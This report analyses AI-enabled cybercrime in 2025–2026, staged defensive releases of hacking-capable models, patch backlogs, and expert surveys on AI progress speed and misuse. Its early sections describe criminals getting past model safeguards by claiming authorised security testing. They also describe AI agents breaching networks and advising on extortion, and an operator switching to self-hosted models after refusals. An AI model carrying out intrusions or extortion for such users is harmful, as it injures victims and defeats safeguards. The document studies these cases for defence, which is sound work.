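In its 2025 report, Anthropic warned that less experienced groups might soon run similar attacks. In late August 2026, the security company Sophos recovered files from the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes how AI agents explored victims' networks with little supervision and sometimes gained full control of them. The gang later named three of those victims on the site where it publishes stolen data. People still carried out the first break-in and launched the ransomware.

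The gang used models from at least four companies, including Anthropic, and told them that it was doing authorised security testing. GTG-1002 had told Claude much the same thing. Developers had most of a year to deal with this known deception, but it still worked. The deception is hard to stop because real security testers make the same requests, and a model can't easily distinguish them from impostors.

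Another security company, Gambit Security, found that the gang had used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. AISI estimated the model's time horizon on hacking problems at only 16 minutes. The gang could do serious damage with a model far behind the frontier, so slower progress in 2026 would not have taken that ability away. Sophos thinks that familiar precautions, such as installing updates promptly and strengthening login checks, still work against such attacks, but that defenders have to respond quickly.

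Some victims have nobody who can respond quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) covers an attack on a group of British schools from 10 to 19 September 2026, in which a criminal encrypted 37 machines. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person had chosen the goals and an AI had handled much of the mechanical work. It inferred this from corrected commands arriving at a similar pace whether the correction was small or large, which is indirect evidence. AI may have saved the attacker some hours of work, but the schools had more than a week to notice the intruder, so having someone watch the network would probably have helped them more than slowing the attacker down.

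AI can also help with extortion after the break-in. In early 2025, contributors to criminal forums were still only discussing whether agents could negotiate with victims. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* describes a gang whose agent studied about half a million stolen files and estimated that the company could pay $500,000. When the company replied that such attacks usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, the agent interpreted the reply as willingness to negotiate and advised the gang on how to present its demand. If agents do this well, a gang could handle more victims at once, but one negotiation doesn't show that they do.

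### One operator and more than 100 victims

In October 2026, eleven months after defenders learned of GTG-1002, a security researcher spent about two weeks watching a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies (Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks*, 2026). The hacker's AI agents attacked over 1,200 websites (Beinsure, *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites*, 2026). Researchers estimated that the whole campaign cost about $5,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars*, 2026).

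These figures imply that about 8% of the attacks succeeded, at a cost of roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per company breached. If people did the work at the same success rate, and each attempt took half a day of skilled labour costing $200, each successful break-in would cost about $2,400. AI can therefore make an attack profitable without making it more likely to succeed. But breaking into a website is often much less serious than taking over a company's network, and a count of victims doesn't measure their losses.

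The security company Acronis found a similar operation, which it calls BOSSAI, on a badly configured server. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that one person used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. He stole medical and personal data from universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped him build his system but refused to carry out attacks, so he used weaker models that he could run himself.

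The refusals made his tools worse but didn't stop him, and he will lose less by switching as open-weight models improve.

### A head start with Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its best model was much better at finding and repairing software flaws than at exploiting them. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in a test where the earlier model had produced two, so anyone who relied on its published assessments had about a month's notice.

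Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, possibly including some that would not release such models safely. It therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

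Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

These are mostly Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders have criticised them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it without details. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public record showed 27 fixed flaws, although the company claimed 88 security advisories. Describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check the details against it.

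The head start over other leading developers was short. By August, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. But OpenAI's model had safeguards, and AISI's tests had found no comparable open-weight model by late July. Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of at least three and a half months over criminals who depend on downloadable models.

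### Could maintainers absorb the reports?

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Anyone can use these projects' code, and volunteers often maintain it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early results, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) adds the number of reports that maintainers had answered. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The figures in all three sources include flaws found by other Claude models.

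| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports acknowledged | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Flaws repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Between the two dates, total reports grew by about 650 a month and repairs by about 100 a month. The number of reported flaws without a known repair rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

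In May, Anthropic attributed the low numbers partly to the usual 90-day repair period, most of which still lay ahead. That no longer explains them, because even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

The situation may be somewhat better than these figures indicate. Anthropic can miss a repair if the maintainer doesn't announce it, and some reports are wrong or describe flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company removed duplicates from the November totals, so the two columns aren't fully comparable. But a flaw counts as repaired once the project has a fix, even if few users have installed it.

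Maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude had found. Of those reviewed, 94% were real. In a similar OpenAI programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits try to reduce the burden on maintainers by checking every report by hand, removing duplicates and writing fixes for them to approve.

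Companies repaired their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff who could change the code without consulting a volunteer. Giving volunteers better AI or a few more months would help less than giving them people to review and test the repairs.

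### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates the dangerous capabilities of its models under its *Preparedness Framework*. A model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for its forthcoming model, Astra.

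OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's models had gone from High to Critical in about seven months, but other defenders had less than four weeks between the August warning and the start of Astra's release on 3 September. The seven months don't measure how fast capability grew, because models of quite different ability can have the same rating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was also rated High.

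OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as another reason for caution. When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on security work, while Daybreak Red gives approved users specialised hacking models.

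When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an offender would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

In November, OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI used it to search Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. The model found 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. After ten days, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws and had repairs waiting for another 43. Fadilpašić (2026) reports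 in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, so attackers may have known about some of them.

OpenAI sent the Linux developers several hundred reports with proposed repairs and planned to send the rest in stages, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote a few days later that fixes seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him and reports that Mozilla has repaired 81 serious Firefox flaws found by the same model. Linux developers have also saved themselves some work by deleting a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of telephone connection, according to TechSpot.

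The clearest defensive success, though small, came from Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, which used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik fixed the flaws, and the team confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had already seen, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

### Who was left out?

Anthropic expanded the programme in June partly because its first group of partners included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access after the expansion, or one in a thousand if 200,000 need it.

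Safeguards also hindered defenders who had ordinary access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models often refused defenders' requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in September that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

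The rules for GPT-6 Cyber exclude many of the organisations that most need help. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) lists conditions including centrally managed devices and strict access controls. Individual researchers can join only by invitation. A small water company whose employees share one password wouldn't qualify. OpenAI has a good reason for the rules, because an attacker who broke into that company could otherwise use the model too.

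Being left out of a staged release matters less to an organisation if its suppliers have access. A clinic doesn't need to search Windows for flaws if Microsoft does, but it needs someone to install the updates. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for essential services, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* includes training and technical support as well as cheaper access. The training and support may help the clinic more than the model would.

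### WannaCry and the year 2000

The WannaCry attack, which predates modern AI, shows how much depends on what people do with the time they have. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. A month later, hackers published a stolen tool for exploiting the flaw. The WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and infected hundreds of thousands of computers around the world.

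WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The service's digital agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April, and most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows for which it was available. Another month would probably have helped some trusts, but others would have needed someone with the authority to interrupt normal work and the duty to check that the patch had been installed.

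In late June, six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya worm spread partly through the same flaw, which was by then widely known to security teams. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, so one unrepaired computer could endanger repaired ones. Even at the repair speed estimated earlier from 2025 records, with 9% of systems never repaired and a half-life of 15 days for the rest, about 15% of systems would still be vulnerable after 59 days.

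The year-2000 problem had a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers had known this for decades, but most large organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s. They then checked and repaired huge amounts of software, at a worldwide cost usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

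People still disagree about whether the work was necessary. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that had done much less also had few serious failures. Defenders, including the software engineer Martyn Thomas, reply that the repair teams found many real faults, and that places that did less work often relied less on computers or used software that others had already repaired. Both sides may be partly right, since a bank's main accounting system could need extensive repairs while a small shop needed hardly any. The case is good evidence that a deadline makes people act, but weaker evidence that the work prevented a disaster.

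Organisations facing AI misuse have no such deadline. An executive in 1998 knew when his systems might fail, but a hospital manager in 2026 doesn't know when an attacker will get a better model or whether he will choose her hospital. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months gave her a rough date, but she had no legal duty to meet it. The year-2000 fault also didn't change, so a good repair was permanent, while a defence against AI-enabled crime may need replacing several times as models improve.

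A regulator could imitate part of the deadline by requiring hospitals to install a critical repair within a fixed number of days. This would help whether AI capabilities grew quickly or gradually, but only if the hospitals had the staff to install it.

### What cases can't show about speed

No single case can show what would have happened if AI had improved at a different speed. Slower progress might have given the Aur0ra gang weaker agents in August 2026, but it might also have left the gang's victims with weaker defensive tools, and the gang could still have used its older model. Some hospitals wasted the two months they had before WannaCry, but we can't tell from that case how many would waste two years.

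The cases are also an unusual sample. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because it could monitor the group's accounts, and Acronis found BOSSAI because its operator had misconfigured a server. The number of reported cases could therefore rise because criminals became more careless, even if crime did not increase.

The staged releases are even harder to judge because their main benefit would be attacks that never happened. If Glasswing partners have fewer serious breaches next year than other companies, the reason may be that Anthropic chose partners with good security. In a fairer test, a developer with more qualified applicants than it can accept would choose among them by lottery. An independent group could then compare breaches and repair times at organisations that got early access with those at organisations that had to wait.

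## Expert surveys, forecasts and exercises

Experts can estimate how attacks would have gone if AI had improved at a different speed, which past cases can't show. Thousands of experts have answered questions about the speed of AI progress and about misuse, but almost always as separate questions.

### Would faster or slower progress be better?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 people took part in the survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that slowing down would help a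 less careful rival.

Among respondents, 39% preferred faster progress, 35% slower progress and 27% the current speed. More respondents wanted much faster progress (16%) than much slower progress (5%).

In the same survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the scenario in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The survey gave engineered viruses as the example, which probably made people think of terrorism more than ransomware. Grace and colleagues can't tell whether respondents thought the scenario was especially likely or especially terrible.

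Only 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress, so if similar people answered both questions, at least 38% were seriously concerned about misuse by dangerous groups but did not share that preference.

The edition published in September 2026 repeats both questions, with similar results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 34% preferred faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share who wanted much slower progress rose to 9%. About 70% were seriously concerned about dangerous groups.

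But AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, before GTG-1002's espionage campaign and the jump in hacking ability in April 2026. Only 10% of the people it invited replied, and it used 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at these conferences.

Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent, much smaller poll. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the poll doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2024.

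The five-year window in AI Impacts' question also mixes the speed of progress with the level of capability reached. A researcher might think AI that can hack a power grid is equally dangerous whether it arrives suddenly or gradually, and still answer "slower" because slower progress would delay its arrival beyond the five years.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part in the survey, raised a related objection. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said its scenarios were unclear about what the imagined AI could do and when. He was talking about human extinction, but the question about dangerous groups has the same problem.

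### How does misuse rank among experts' worries?

Misuse looks less dominant when people have to name their biggest worry. Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey in which 11% of AI researchers said malicious use worried them most and another 10% said misuse. Only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. Portfolio notes that the question was open-ended and that more than 4,000 researchers answered it.

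*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts picked the three risks that most concerned them for 2025–2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often, though by only 26.8% of the experts. That is more than twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random.

In 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance a much narrower question. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several explanations, including war, deliberate misuse and different ways of losing control of AI. Respondents disagreed considerably and had little confidence in their estimates. The write-up says to take the results with "a grain of salt".

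The definitions also understate misuse as this report defines it. If a government used AI weapons in a war that wouldn't have happened without AI, the resulting catastrophe counted as war rather than misuse.

Shares like these can't show how takeoff speed affects misuse, even if the estimates are accurate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% from losing control of AI and 2% from misuse, so misuse accounts for 20% of the total. If a slower takeoff cut the risk from losing control to 3% and left the risk from misuse at 2%, misuse's share would double to 40%, although a catastrophe from misuse would be no more likely.

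Risk estimates also depend on which experts are surveyed. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

### What experts say about speed itself

Some surveys ask about takeoff speed separately from the date when powerful AI arrives. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%, so most respondents thought a very fast takeoff was possible but unlikely.

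Answers to other questions in the survey were more favourable to a fast takeoff. The median respondent gave about an even chance that one argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. Question wording clearly affects the answers, so neither result is a precise estimate of takeoff speed.

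The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The forecasters raised their estimates to 18% for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. They therefore distinguished speed from capability but thought that one affects the other.

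None of these questions covers how a fast takeoff would affect crime. The closest evidence is in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress in secret. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. The interviewees' fears about fast growth were therefore mostly of abuse by a few powerful actors, which fits the earlier argument about a decisive lead better than it fits fears of fraud rings.

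### The biological risk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the study whose design comes closest to this report's question. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for scenarios in which AI had particular abilities.

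In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated the annual biorisk at 0.3% without certain AI abilities and 1.5% if AI gained several of them, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on the AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, so the experts thought these two measures could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The screening would also work against someone using an open-weight model without safeguards.

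Both estimates are for the same year, so the difference measures the effect of capability, not speed. One respondent may have imagined a sudden breakthrough in 2027, and another a steady improvement that gave laboratories years of warning. The Institute could isolate the effect of speed by describing the same capability to all respondents, but telling half that it arrived suddenly and half that it arrived gradually.

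For cyber risk, the nearest equivalent is Halstead and Righetti's survey about computer worms. It also compared two levels of capability in the same year, but its question about a four-month head start for trusted defenders is more relevant to speed than anything in the biology study. That question changes how much time defenders have while keeping attackers' capability the same. However, the answers don't show whether gradual growth would give defenders that time.

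### When forecasts run late

Most participants in the biology study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests then showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched them.

Forecasts of AI's progress on software tasks also look slow. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey began, the longest such task was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, so both expected the length to double about every seven months. AISI had found a doubling time of 4.2 months in METR's data. At that rate, the length would reach about six hours by the end of the year.

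The same difference matters more over longer periods. The median expert expected AI to reach a task length of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If task length kept doubling every 4.2 months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

Defenders have a shorter adaptation buffer when a capability arrives earlier than forecast, because they start preparing too late. Suppose experts predict that a frontier model will gain some capability in 2031, and a water company plans to start preparing two years before that. If open-weight models follow six months after the frontier model, the company expects to have two and a half years to prepare. If the frontier model gains the capability a year early and the lag is still six months, the company has only a year and a half.

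More generally, a company that plans to start *w* years before the predicted date has *w* + *L* − *e* years, where *L* is the lag and *e* is the number of years by which the capability arrives early. If the company hasn't started when the frontier model appears, it can start then, and has *L* years if it notices at once. If the capability arrives in 2026, five years ahead of the forecast, the company therefore has six months.

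Steady growth should reduce this problem, because each new model gives forecasters a chance to correct their forecasts. But the corrections have to be large enough, and AISI's repeated corrections during 2026 were too small. Someone also has to tell the water company that the forecast date has changed.

Forecasters don't always underestimate the speed of AI progress. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the predicted dates for 15 of them moved later. Forecasters may also overestimate how much AI that scores well on tests helps with practical work. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which some people had access to language models while they did laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk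 of a major outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than the biology experts.

The trial suggests that a water company shouldn't assume attacks will begin as soon as AI passes a test. The delay may be shorter for hacking, which needs little physical work.

### Exercises with officials

In an exercise, officials respond to imagined events instead of giving numerical estimates. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis simulation in Washington on AI and national security. The Institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session in which participants learned about the organization's research and then worked through crisis scenarios.

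Such exercises can show that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody knows who may disconnect a hospital's network. They can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because the organisers decide what happens. They also tend to make defenders look quicker than they would be in a real attack, because everyone needed is already present and available.

A workshop in Ottawa two weeks earlier dealt more directly with speed. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible paths for AI until 2030. They range from the slowest, "stall", in which AI hardly improves, to the fastest, "exponential", in which it far surpasses human ability in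 most or all fields.

Each path ends at a different level of capability, so the workshop couldn't separate the effect of speed from that of level either. Participants could compare a slow path to weak AI with a fast path to superintelligence, but not a slow and a fast path to the same hacking ability. The scenarios also differed in the number of leading developers and the degree of control over AI.

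Even so, the workshop's overview lists misuse as the main risk of the stall scenario, where progress is slowest. The faster scenarios have other main risks, such as global tyranny or war between states with superintelligent AI. The overview gives only the most prominent risks for each scenario, so it doesn't show that participants expected less misuse with faster progress.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that a stall in AI progress would not stop AI from transforming society, because people would keep finding uses for existing systems, as they did with electricity. Criminals would also keep finding uses for these systems. For this scenario, the overview recommends that governments promote AI adoption and strengthen cyber defences. A government could start on both without knowing how fast AI capabilities will grow.
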